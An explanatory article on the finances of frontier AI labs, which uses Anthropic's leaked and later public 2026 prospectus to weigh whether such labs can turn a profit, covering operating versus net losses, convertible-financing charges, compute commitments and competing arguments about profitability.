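# Whether frontier AI labs can turn a profit after Anthropic's 2026 prospectus leak

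## What the leaked prospectus showed and how to read its losses

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They make money by selling access to their models, and their largest expense is usually compute, the processing capacity that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Labs need compute both to train new models and to serve them, which means running the finished models to answer customers. For years outsiders could only guess whether such a company would ever turn a profit, because Anthropic and OpenAI were private and published no accounts. In September 2026 Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and the company had lost $42 billion. Citing the same accounts,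 some have since argued that profit at a frontier lab is a leap of faith, while others hold that the underlying business already makes money despite the reported losses.

Former OpenAI employees, including chief executive Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes Claude, a family of models that people use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software. Claude Code, an assistant for programmers, has been especially popular. Metered use, which customers pay for by the token (a small unit of text), brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Much of the revenue comes from companies. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous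 twelve months, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

In the United States, a company files its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, as part of a registration statement called Form S-1. The prospectus contains the company's accounts, a long list of risks and the terms of the sale. A company may first submit a confidential draft for SEC staff to review before anyone else reads it. Anthropic did so on June 1, 2026, and announced the submission in a short notice that gave no share price and left open whether a sale would follow (Anthropic, 2026).

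The draft stayed private until September 28, when Reuters published *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The Financial Times ran figures from the draft the same evening, and Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters. For the next four weeks, almost everyone else relied on second-hand accounts. Dina (2026), for example, wrote in *We must pay Google the difference* that The Next Web, which published the article, had not seen the draft.

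The early reports were second-hand, but they match later documents where the two can be compared. The Financial Times reported second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion, and the public accounts later showed $11.555 billion. The 2025 figures below come from the leaked draft, and there is no obvious reason to distrust them.

### The accounts for 2025

Revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, up 1,088% from 2024, according to *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) put the 2024 figure at about $400 million.

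Operating expenses, the total cost of running the company that year, came to $12.65 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up 58% of this, or $7.33 billion, three times as much as in 2024. That is about $1.60 for every dollar customers paid Anthropic. The other $5.3 billion covered everything else, including salaries.

The operating loss was $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion in 2024. Compute made up 58% of expenses, which is the meaningful way to measure its share. Deutscher instead puts compute at more than 91% of the operating loss, but the loss is only the spending that revenue didn't cover, so a single cost can't usefully be described as a share of it. With slightly higher revenue and the same spending, compute would have been more than 100% of the loss.

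Anthropic's loss nearly tripled in 2025, to $8.06 billion, but its revenue grew about twelvefold. It lost about $1.75 for each dollar of sales, down from more than $7 in 2024. A company that loses less per dollar of sales each year may be on its way to profit, or its total loss may grow larger than anyone will finance. One year's accounts are not enough to tell which.

Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.28 billion in cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments, enough to cover about two and a half years of losses at the 2025 rate. It had also committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over roughly a decade, which it can pay for only with revenue or money from new investors.

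### Why the net loss was $42 billion

Most coverage headlined Anthropic's net loss of about $42 billion, the figure left after every item in the accounts, rather than its revenue or operating loss. Nolan's September article opened with the company "burning cash" and losing that amount, which conflates cash burn with net loss. Anthropic could not have burned $42 billion on operations in 2025, since its operating expenses for the year were less than a third of that amount.

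About $34 billion of the net loss was an accounting charge. Reuters explained that some of the money Anthropic had raised was convertible into its shares, and that the charge recorded the increase in that financing's estimated value. The charge and the $8.06 billion operating loss total about $42 billion, which is nearly all of the net loss.

Much of the financing was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares on terms agreed when the loan is made. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, Amazon's quarterly report to the SEC lists $8.0 billion of Anthropic convertible notes bought between 2023 and 2025.

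An invented example shows how a note like this produces a loss. A start-up with 90 million shares borrows $100 million from an investor, who may swap the loan for 10 million new shares. Other investors are paying $10 a share at the time, so the new shares would also be worth $100 million, and the start-up records a debt of that amount.

A year later the business is doing well and new investors pay $50 a share. The note now converts into shares worth $500 million. If the start-up carries the note at fair value, meaning roughly what it would sell for today, the debt on its books grows from $100 million to $500 million. Accountants record the $400 million increase as an expense on the income statement. If the start-up also lost $20 million on its operations, it reports a net loss of $420 million, even though it has paid the investor nothing.

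Suppose the following year goes badly and the shares fall to $20. The note is now worth $200 million, and the $300 million reduction in debt counts as income. With the same operating loss of $20 million, the start-up reports a net profit of $280 million. For a company financed this way, net income moves in roughly the opposite direction from its valuation.

When the investor converts, the debt disappears and the company issues 10 million new shares, but still no cash leaves the company. The other shareholders bear the cost. They own 90% of the company instead of all of it, and they received $100 million for a tenth that would have sold for $500 million after the good year. That dilution affects what a share is worth, but not whether customers pay more for the product than it costs to provide.

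Anthropic's valuation has risen like the start-up's in its good year, but faster. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to the table of funding rounds in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Fortune (2026) put the valuation at $183 billion by the time of the magazine's December 2025 cover story and $965 billion by June 2026. The estimated value of the notes rose too, tripling over 2025, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne carried as *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026). The $102 billion in that headline is in Singapore dollars.

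### The same reading for 2026

That Reuters report, published in October and based on a later draft, gave a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, which the public filing confirmed a few days later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, correctly called it one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded, but it reveals very little about Anthropic's business because $72.4 billion of it was the charge for convertible financing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026), the charge covered convertible notes, derivative liabilities (obligations whose size depends on another price, such as the share price) and SAFEs (contracts under which an investor pays now for shares the company will issue later). The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million, less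 than 1% of the net loss.

In the third quarter, July to September, the net loss was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion was the same kind of charge. The operating loss was $567 million.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the figures come from | Leaked draft | Public filing, October 26 | Amended filing, November 2 |
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
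| Operating loss | 8.06 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Charge for convertible financing | about 34 | 72.4 | 21.9 |
| Other items (by subtraction) | close to zero | about 7.7 | about 0.8 |
| Net loss | about 42 | 80.7 | 23.3 |

It is safer to look up the operating loss directly than to calculate it by subtracting the charge from the net loss. The subtraction roughly works for 2025, but for the first half of 2026 it gives $8.3 billion, twelve times the real operating loss, because about $7.7 billion of the net loss is in the row of other items. Neither Nolan nor EconoTimes broke that amount down, and it would be a mistake to assume it was all paper or all cash.

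Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94 billion came from the charge, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Over the same period the company's available funds grew substantially. It had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, compared with $20.28 billion of cash and investments in December. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the September total includes an undrawn credit line. Some of the money also came from investors; Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* records a $65 billion funding round in May. The investor enthusiasm that let Anthropic raise so much also increased the value of the notes,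 and therefore the reported loss.

The charge should eventually end, because once a holder has exchanged a note for ordinary shares, the company no longer has that debt to revalue. Amazon's notes are converting into non-voting preferred shares, according to capefearadvisors. Net losses may therefore shrink sharply in coming quarters even if the business does not improve. If the $42 billion is dismissed as an accounting effect, that reduction in losses should be dismissed for the same reason.

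### Five measures and the question of profit

People who argue about whether Anthropic is profitable often use different measures of profit. Five are common, and their results differ widely in the recent figures.

*Run rate* is recent revenue multiplied up to a full year. It doesn't measure profit, though enthusiasts sometimes treat it as if it did. Futurum Group gives Anthropic's run rate as $1 billion in December 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. Actual revenue for 2025 was about half the later figure, because a run rate applies the strongest recent revenue to all twelve months, including those when the company was much smaller. Setting a year's costs against a year-end run rate would therefore make a fast-growing company's finances look far better than they were. Multiplying revenue for the third quarter of 2026 by four gives about $68 billion a year, whereas actual revenue for the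 first nine months was $33.2 billion.

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, estimated Anthropic's at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026, using compute data before the public filing came out. If that is right, Anthropic kept roughly $5 billion of its $11.6 billion in revenue after paying to run Claude for its customers, which makes the business comfortably profitable on this measure. But gross margin usually leaves out training, research salaries and most other overheads, so a lab with a healthy gross margin could still run out of money.

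*Adjusted operating profit* is a company's operating result without the costs it chooses to exclude. US accounting rules do not define it, so companies calculate it differently. Anthropic excludes share-based pay and the charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was $2.463 billion, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter.

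The exclusions total about $3 billion for the third quarter, of which $2 billion is the donation programme and the remaining $1 billion or so is presumably share-based pay. Excluding the donations seems fair when judging the economics of AI models, since a lab can exist without matching its staff's gifts. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify. It uses no cash, but staff would want higher salaries if they did not get it, and a lab cannot build models without them. To Anthropic's credit, the adjusted profit is still calculated after compute costs, including the cost of training.

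*Operating profit or loss* includes all of those costs: compute for training and serving, salaries, share-based pay and the donations. It excludes interest, tax and changes in the value of financing. By this measure, the company lost $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of revenue, after making a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

*Net profit or loss* includes everything, and for Anthropic the notes affect it far more than anything else. The third-quarter loss of $23.3 billion was larger than the quarter's revenue.

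So it is accurate to say that Anthropic earned $2.5 billion, lost about half a billion or lost $23 billion between July and September 2026, depending on the measure. The operating result is the best of the five measures for judging whether a frontier lab can earn more than its compute costs, because it includes the whole compute bill for the period and excludes the revaluation of old loans. Its main weakness is that it combines the cost of serving current customers with the cost of training models that will bring in revenue only later. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how to treat the training cost.

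### From the draft to the share sale

The leaked draft was the main source for only a few weeks. Three later steps replaced it:

- On October 26, 2026 Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the price range and the number of shares blank, and its cover warned that the information was incomplete and might change. The interim accounts ran to June 30.
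- On November 2 the company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added the third quarter. Auditors had not audited the interim figures.
- On November 18 the SEC declared the registration effective and Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion in all. Some $79 billion of that, before fees, was for the company and the rest for existing shareholders who were selling. Trading was due to begin on the Nasdaq exchange the next day under the symbol ANT.

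## The case that profit is a leap of faith

Those who call profit at a frontier lab a leap of faith argue that the labs have already committed to most of their future costs, while customers have committed to very little of the revenue needed to cover them. Anyone who expects a profit is therefore trusting customers to buy far more than they have agreed to. Losses alone wouldn't support this argument, since plenty of companies lose money while they grow.

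Anthropic made much the same point about itself in its amended prospectus, warning that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its "substantial and growing financial obligations" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence that Anthropic will struggle to make a profit. But the company also expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and to incur about $448 billion of that before the end of 2030.

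A much weaker version of the argument relies on the net loss. *Anthropic's Financial Situation May Explain Why Dario Amodei Looks So Terrified All the Time* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, compares the $80 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 with $13 billion a year earlier. Wilkins concludes that there is "simply no way" for Anthropic to recover if losses keep growing far faster than revenue. He writes that revenue grew by $1.1 billion, but it grew from about that amount. *We Are All Junior Talent Now*, by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, puts revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.2 billion and the increase at fourteenfold. Wilkins also omits that most of the loss was the charge for convertible financing. Even with that charge included, revenue grew proportionally faster than the net loss, which grew about sixfold.

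Rubio-Licht makes a similar mistake by blaming the third-quarter net loss largely on computing costs, when nearly all of it was the same kind of charge. The better sceptical argument doesn't depend on the net loss.

### The argument in five premises

Different writers supply different parts of it. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Each generation of models costs more to produce than the last.
2. A lab that stops training new models loses its customers.
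3. Rival labs and cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down.
4. A lab's bills are largely fixed, but its revenue is not.
5. Profit therefore depends on growth that no company has yet sustained.

Sceptics can illustrate rising costs with an example from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (profit-and-loss accounts) quotes a conversation between Amodei and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Amodei imagines a lab that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. The lab also spends $1 billion in 2024 training the next model, so it loses $800 million that year, leaving aside the cost of serving customers. If the pattern repeats, in 2025 the lab earns $2 billion from the second model, spends $10 billion training a third and loses $8 billion.

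Amodei means this to be reassuring, because every model earns back twice what it cost. A sceptic would reply that, by the same numbers, the lab's loss grows tenfold each year until it stops increasing its training budget.

Anthropic's real accounts look much better than the example. Its operating loss shrank sharply in the first half of 2026, even though it was still training new models. Rising costs are a problem only if revenue fails to keep up. By the second quarter, revenue was outpacing compute costs, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. But in the third quarter, compute rose to 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Sceptics are right that costs are rising, but they need other evidence to show that a lab's revenue can't outgrow them.

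The argument rests mainly on the claim that a lab can't stop training. Dubach argues that if a lab skipped its next model and collected the income from its current one, open-source models would catch up and offer the same capabilities for much less. A lab has nothing comparable to the patents that a drug company can live off for years after cutting its research budget, so on this view training is closer to routine maintenance than to an investment the lab could postpone. If a lab must spend more than its current model earns to produce the next one, Dubach writes, the path to profit is unclear and may not exist.

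Anthropic seems to agree that falling behind is dangerous. Although the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company is already profitable, he writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. According to him, the company claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

How quickly customers would leave is much less certain. Businesses that have built Claude into their software would need time to switch, and some might never do so. The danger also depends on what other labs do. If several ran short of money and cut training together, they could do so without falling behind one another, though open models would still be gaining on all of them.

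When buyers regard two products as interchangeable, competition pushes the price towards the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI model, that is the cost of running it for customers, and a price that low leaves nothing to pay for training. A lab can charge more only while its model is noticeably better than the cheaper ones.

There are already signs of a price war. *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) describes how OpenAI used deep discounts to win business from Anthropic. Rippling, which sells software for managing staff, moved its coding work to OpenAI, and the programming platform Replit was among the other companies offered discounts. Parekh quotes Jeff Bezos's line "Your margin is my opportunity", and Anthropic's margin is large enough to attract competitors if PitchBook's estimate of 44% is about right. But this is weak evidence that frontier models are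 becoming interchangeable, because it involves only a few named customers in the weeks before a share sale, and OpenAI may be selling at prices it can't sustain.

The claims about training and prices are in slight tension. If AI progress stays fast, labs can charge more for the best models because they remain clearly better than the cheap ones, but labs have to keep paying for bigger training runs. If progress slows, labs can save on training, but cheap models have time to catch up. A sceptic has to argue that labs lose money either way. That may be true, but in the slow case it requires prices to fall faster than training costs, and none of these writers shows that they would.

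### Fixed bills and uncertain revenue

Kahn (2026) makes the most concrete of the sceptical points in the Fortune article *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic owes its cloud suppliers enormous sums whatever happens, but its customers can leave at any time, so its margins would come under heavy pressure if demand slowed. The company acknowledged this mismatch in its filing. In a passage that Rubio-Licht quotes, it described its revenue as "primarily consumption-based" and said that long-term contracts don't cover much of it.

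In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $58 on compute and $45 on everything else for every $100 of revenue, so it lost about $3. With revenue 20% lower, at $80, it would have lost about $11 if it could have cut its compute bill in proportion, or $23 if the whole compute bill were fixed. Fixed costs also help when revenue rises. If revenue had been 20% higher and Anthropic could have served the extra customers with the compute it had already paid for, it would have made $17.

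Some customers may want to spend less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that an early Anthropic investor saw companies starting to notice how large their Claude bills were and thought the risk worth monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called corporate concern over AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

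Axios also repeated a consultant's story about a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic's revenue averaged less than $4 billion a month in the second quarter, so one customer's mistake would have made up more than an eighth of a typical month's revenue. That is hard to believe without more detail. The investor's worry is more plausible, but it hasn't yet shown up in total sales. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, after Axios published the article.

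A data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve, so a lab has to order compute for customers it doesn't have yet, and it could go bankrupt even if revenue grows almost as much as it forecast. In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and could in theory pass $1 trillion by the time new data centres were ready. But if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

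He said he couldn't buy that much, and Anthropic hasn't. The $448 billion it expects to incur by the end of 2030 averages about $105 billion a year. If all of that is for compute, and compute stays at 58% of revenue, the share at which the company nearly broke even in the third quarter, revenue would have to average about $180 billion a year. The current rate is about $68 billion. Steady growth of roughly 50% a year would be enough, and would bring revenue to a rate of about $380 billion a year by the end of 2030.

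This estimate is rough. Part of the $448 billion is for other things, which lowers the growth required, but Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has signed up for, which raises it.

A single year of such growth would not be new, even at this size, but four in a row would be very unusual. Anthropic grew almost as much in the third quarter alone, though its growth had slowed from 144% the quarter before. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, more than doubled its revenue from a similar starting point, going from $61 billion to $130 billion in the year to January 2025. But Nvidia is an awkward precedent, because much of its growth came from AI companies and their cloud suppliers buying chips, and that spending depends on the same hopes about future revenue.

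The sceptics' final premise is therefore too strong, at least for the commitments up to 2030. Anthropic needs several more years of very fast growth, though much slower than its growth so far. It is reasonable to doubt that this will happen, but the argument does not show that it can't.

### Losing money now, never making any, and never making enough

Sceptics often conflate three claims: that labs lose money today, that they will never earn an operating profit, and that profits will come but will be too small to justify what investors paid. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can consistently accept any one of them while rejecting the other two.

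Anthropic is only narrowly unprofitable now. Its operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $1.3 billion, less than 4% of revenue. It made an operating profit in the second quarter and would have made one in the third without the donation programme. Mowshowitz calls the company already profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

Four consecutive quarters of operating profit, after training costs and share-based pay, would be enough to show that a lab can turn a profit. One quarter is too short, because a single expensive contract or training run can determine whether the lab reports a profit or a loss.

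Anthropic earned an operating profit in the second quarter, so the literal claim that a lab will never earn one is already false. Wilkins comes close to that claim, although he makes his conclusion conditional on losses continuing to outpace revenue. A more defensible claim is that no lab can stay profitable while it keeps training models good enough to compete. To refute that, a lab would have to pay for a more expensive successor model out of its operating revenue and still make a profit over several years, preferably including one in which growth slowed sharply. A profit that came from cutting back on training would count only if customers stayed. That would disprove the claim that labs can't stop training, on which most of the sceptical argument depends.

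The sceptics would be much more likely to be right if compute costs outgrew revenue for a year or more, if price cuts wiped out most of the gross margin, or if a lab had to ask its suppliers to renegotiate. Still, no number of annual losses could prove that profit will never come.

The claim that profits will be too small is the hardest to refute, and an operating profit alone does not refute it. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (Rolfes, 2026), a PitchBook research note from June, distinguishes business quality from price on its cover: "Quality confirmed. Price pending." A company can have an excellent business and still be a bad investment at $965 billion, the valuation Rolfes was examining.

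To give an investor who buys at that valuation a return of 10% a year, the company would need to earn about $97 billion a year after tax, assuming profits eventually level off. If it kept 20% of its revenue as profit, it would need about $480 billion in revenue, seven times the current rate. If the profits took many years to arrive, it would need even more to make up for the years without a return.

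The requirement is far lower if "the money invested" means the cash that Anthropic has received. Mowshowitz puts that at $141 billion before the share sale, with $131 billion still on hand. A 10% return on $141 billion is about $14 billion a year, which Anthropic could earn on roughly its current revenue if it kept 20% as profit. The people who invested at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025 could do very well even if everyone who bought shares at the listing is disappointed. Whether AI profits will justify the investment therefore depends on which investors are meant.

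Suppliers and lenders, not only investors in the labs, have staked money on the labs' growth, and the technology writer Ed Zitron has concentrated on them. *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) lists his recent work, including a two-part guide to AI debt, an analysis of what he calls the "dubious" impact of generative AI on the global economy, and an article on how OpenAI will eventually "kill" Oracle, which supplies it with computing capacity. A supplier can lose heavily even if its customer survives, for example if the customer negotiates a lower price.

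Suppliers are knowingly taking on some of this risk. Broadcom, which designs chips, is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal, a form of guarantee that leaves it exposed if the money to pay for the chips doesn't arrive. Dina's article on the deal opens with the quotation "Paying for it requires revenue from end customers."

For shareholders, after-tax profits would refute the claim if they were large enough to justify the price shareholders paid and lasted long enough to compensate them for waiting. For lenders and suppliers, payment in full and on time would refute it. A high share price would not, because it is a forecast of the profits in dispute.

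## The case that the business is already profitable beneath the losses

Optimists accept that the labs have reported losses, but argue that annual accounts record the cost of a model in one year and most of its income in the next, so a fast-growing lab can report a loss even when every model it sells pays for itself. On this view, Anthropic had a good business well before its accounts began to show one in the second quarter of 2026.

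### Each model as its own company

Dario Amodei made the best-known version of the argument to John Collison in August 2025, in the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. His example, which sceptics now quote against him, is an imaginary lab whose training budget rises tenfold a year while each model earns back twice its cost. Amodei suggested treating each model as a separate company. The first spent $100 million and took in $200 million, so it made money. The lab as a whole reports a loss because it is also "founding another company that's much more expensive", as quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*.

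| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the previous year's model | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cost of training the next model | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Result in the yearly accounts | −0.1 | −0.8 | −8 |
| Result with each training cost moved to the year the model earns | 0 | +0.1 | +1 |

Companies already account for factories with the method used for models in the bottom row. A carmaker that builds a $10 billion plant spreads the cost over the years the plant runs, so it doesn't show a $10 billion loss in the year of construction. But US accounting rules generally require companies to record research as an expense when they spend the money. If Amodei's lab could spread the cost of its models as a carmaker does with its plants, it would never have reported a loss.

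The lab would still have needed $8 billion from investors in 2025, because recording a cost in a later year doesn't change when the cash is spent. If investors lose faith in the next model, the lab can't train it.

The lab's profit or loss each year depends on how many times over a model earns back its training cost and how many times larger this year's training budget is than last year's. The first number minus the second, multiplied by last year's budget, gives the result. For 2025, that is (2 − 10) × $1 billion, a loss of $8 billion. If each model earns back twice its training cost, as in this example, the lab could make a profit while still raising its budget, provided the budget less than doubles each year.

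The $10 billion model from 2025 earns $20 billion in 2026. What the lab reports from then on depends on how much it spends on successors:

| Training budget after 2025 | Result in 2026 ($bn) | Result in 2027 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold each year | −80 | −800 |
| Doubles each year | 0 | 0 |
| Rises by half each year | +5 | +7.5 |
| Stays at $10 billion | +10 | +10 |
| Falls to zero | +20 | 0 |

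With a flat budget, a single year's profit more than covers the $8.9 billion the lab had lost since 2023. Cutting training altogether gives the highest profit in 2026 but leaves no business in 2027, because each model here earns for only one year. A big profit at a real lab could likewise mean that it has stopped funding the models it will need later.

Amodei described two ways the growth in budgets might end. Labs might become unable to make models any larger, in which case a lab would become "a large, very profitable business". Or models might stop improving, in which case the lab would have wasted the money it spent on its last model and would return to its earlier size.

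The second ending is worse than he made it sound. Suppose the $10 billion model were no better than its predecessor and earned the same $2 billion. The lab would lose $8 billion on it, about seven times the combined profit of the first two models. When budgets rise tenfold a year, the newest model accounts for about 90% of everything the lab has ever spent on training, and nobody yet knows what that model will earn. Even if every earlier model made a profit, that record covers only about 10% of the spending.

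The 2025 example also left out the cost of serving customers. Amodei included it early in 2026, when he described a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. That model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company reports a loss because it is spending $10 billion on the next one. After serving costs, the model earns three times its training cost, so the lab could triple its training budget each year without losing money. Amodei estimated that the whole industry's compute was also growing roughly threefold a year.

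### Profit and loss as forecasting errors

In 2026, Amodei gave another explanation for losses. A lab orders compute before it knows how much its customers will want, then uses whatever is left over for training. It makes a profit if it underestimated demand and a loss if it overestimated demand.

In his example a lab buys $100 billion of compute for the year and plans to use half for customers and half for training. The $50 billion for customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If the lab buys the same compute but customers spend only $90 billion, serving them takes $30 billion of compute, training gets the other $70 billion, and the lab loses $10 billion. If customers instead want to spend $210 billion, the same purchase yields a $110 billion profit but leaves only $30 billion of compute for training.

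Before costs other than compute, the lab makes money whenever its gross margin is larger than the share of its compute that goes to training. In the planned case, the gross margin is 67% and the training share is 50%. Amodei expects the industry to settle into that pattern because larger training runs bring diminishing returns. He argued that raising the training share from 50% to 70% would make the next model only somewhat better, and that the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

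The costs he leaves aside are large. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 43 cents of every dollar of revenue on things other than compute. At that rate, the lab in his example would spend another $65 billion and lose about $15 billion. Anthropic made a profit that quarter because it spent only 48 cents of each dollar on compute, compared with 67 cents in the example.

That profit fits Amodei's account well. Late in 2025, Fortune reported projections that Anthropic would break even in 2028, two years ahead of OpenAI. The first quarterly operating profit came about two years earlier than projected, after revenue had more than doubled in three months. Anthropic could hardly have planned for growth that fast, and it couldn't have bought enough compute quickly to match it.

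Some commentators had already argued in the spring that Anthropic would find it hard to lose money. Its revenue was then running at about $44 billion a year. A gigawatt of AI compute (a data centre's size is usually measured by the electricity it draws) costs roughly $12 billion to $15 billion a year, so that revenue could have paid for 3 or 4 gigawatts. The commentators estimated that Anthropic had only 1 to 1.5 gigawatts of its own, costing at most about $25 billion a year, and it would have struggled to buy much more because almost nobody had large amounts of spare capacity to sell. The surplus was much smaller than these figures suggest, because Anthropic also had to pay staff and cloud providers kept part of the revenue when they sold Claude to their own customers. But the estimate of compute costs held up, as Anthropic's bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion, or about $22 billion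 a year.

The same argument implies that the profit won't last. A lab that is short of compute will buy more when it can, and the commentators expected Anthropic to return to losses as soon as it could do so. Compute did take a larger share of revenue in the third quarter, but Anthropic would still have made an operating profit without its donation programme. Optimists can fairly say that a loss from buying more compute would be a choice. But if a shortage of compute caused the second-quarter profit, that quarter is weak evidence of what Anthropic would earn with all the compute it wanted.

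### What optimists found in the public filing

The October 26 filing gave optimists real accounts to cite. Mowshowitz listed among his main conclusions that Anthropic is profitable and "has spent very little money". He dismissed the $80 billion net loss because investors had, in practice, already converted the notes that caused it.

His evidence of profit is cash flow, which counts money when it enters or leaves the bank. Operations brought in $3.93 billion more than they used in the first half of 2026, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. A year earlier, they had used $1.5 billion more than they brought in, Parekh reports. Anthropic also spent $482 million on equipment and other lasting assets, which Tully found surprisingly little. That left about $3.45 billion in cash after these purchases, known as free cash flow.

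Yet Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months. Part of the gap comes from costs that use no cash, mainly pay in shares. Anthropic's adjusted figure, which leaves out some costs, is a profit of $1.62 billion. The remaining $2.3 billion probably reflects timing, such as customers paying in advance and bills that weren't yet due, along with interest on the company's savings. The benefit from timing is greatest while a company is growing quickly, and it can reverse when growth slows.

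Mowshowitz is right that the business produced cash, but calling the half-year profitable is too generous, because only the second quarter made an operating profit. By subtraction, the first-quarter operating loss was about $1.7 billion.

The change between those two quarters may be better evidence for his side than the cash flow. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion and total costs by about $4.2 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with about 61 cents in added costs. If that ratio had continued, operating profit would have grown quickly. But that ratio reflects a single jump during a compute shortage, and costs can catch up once new capacity arrives.

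Anthropic has mostly leased its computers, and those payments reduce operating cash flow. Tully reports that the company now plans to buy the chips itself in some cases. Those purchases would count as capital spending, so future operating cash flow could look healthy even as free cash flow fell.

Mowshowitz bases his point about Anthropic's low spending on the $131 billion it still had in June, out of $141 billion raised. (Tully gives a lower figure of $122 billion for cash and short-term investments.) But that balance is due more to investors' recent enthusiasm than to thrift. Parekh reports that financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, so the company had raised only about $30 billion before then. It ended 2025 with $20.28 billion, so it had used roughly a third of the money raised by that point.

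Even so, Anthropic used up only about $10 billion to build a company that sold $11.6 billion of its product in one quarter. Judged on cash alone, it needed remarkably little money to reach its present size. It is unclear how much it will need to grow further. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said in June that training costs push companies like hers to sell shares to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). A lab that could comfortably fund its next models from what its current ones earn would have less need to sell shares.

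Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, was more guarded after reading all 421 pages of the filing. He was impressed by the operating profit and by the cash reserves, which at the end of June exceeded those of every non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. But he thought the next couple of years could be difficult, because Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover its compute commitments.

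Williams thought the biggest open question was why growth slowed in the third quarter. He wrote that Anthropic will easily be able to pay if revenue keeps growing exponentially for another year, but could struggle if the market for Claude Code and its other products is nearly saturated. Mowshowitz leaned towards the view that Anthropic's models had temporarily slipped in quality relative to OpenAI's, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

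His explanation is more encouraging about the next few months than about the per-model argument. If a few disappointing releases can slow a company's growth that much, each new model carries a serious risk of earning less than its predecessors.

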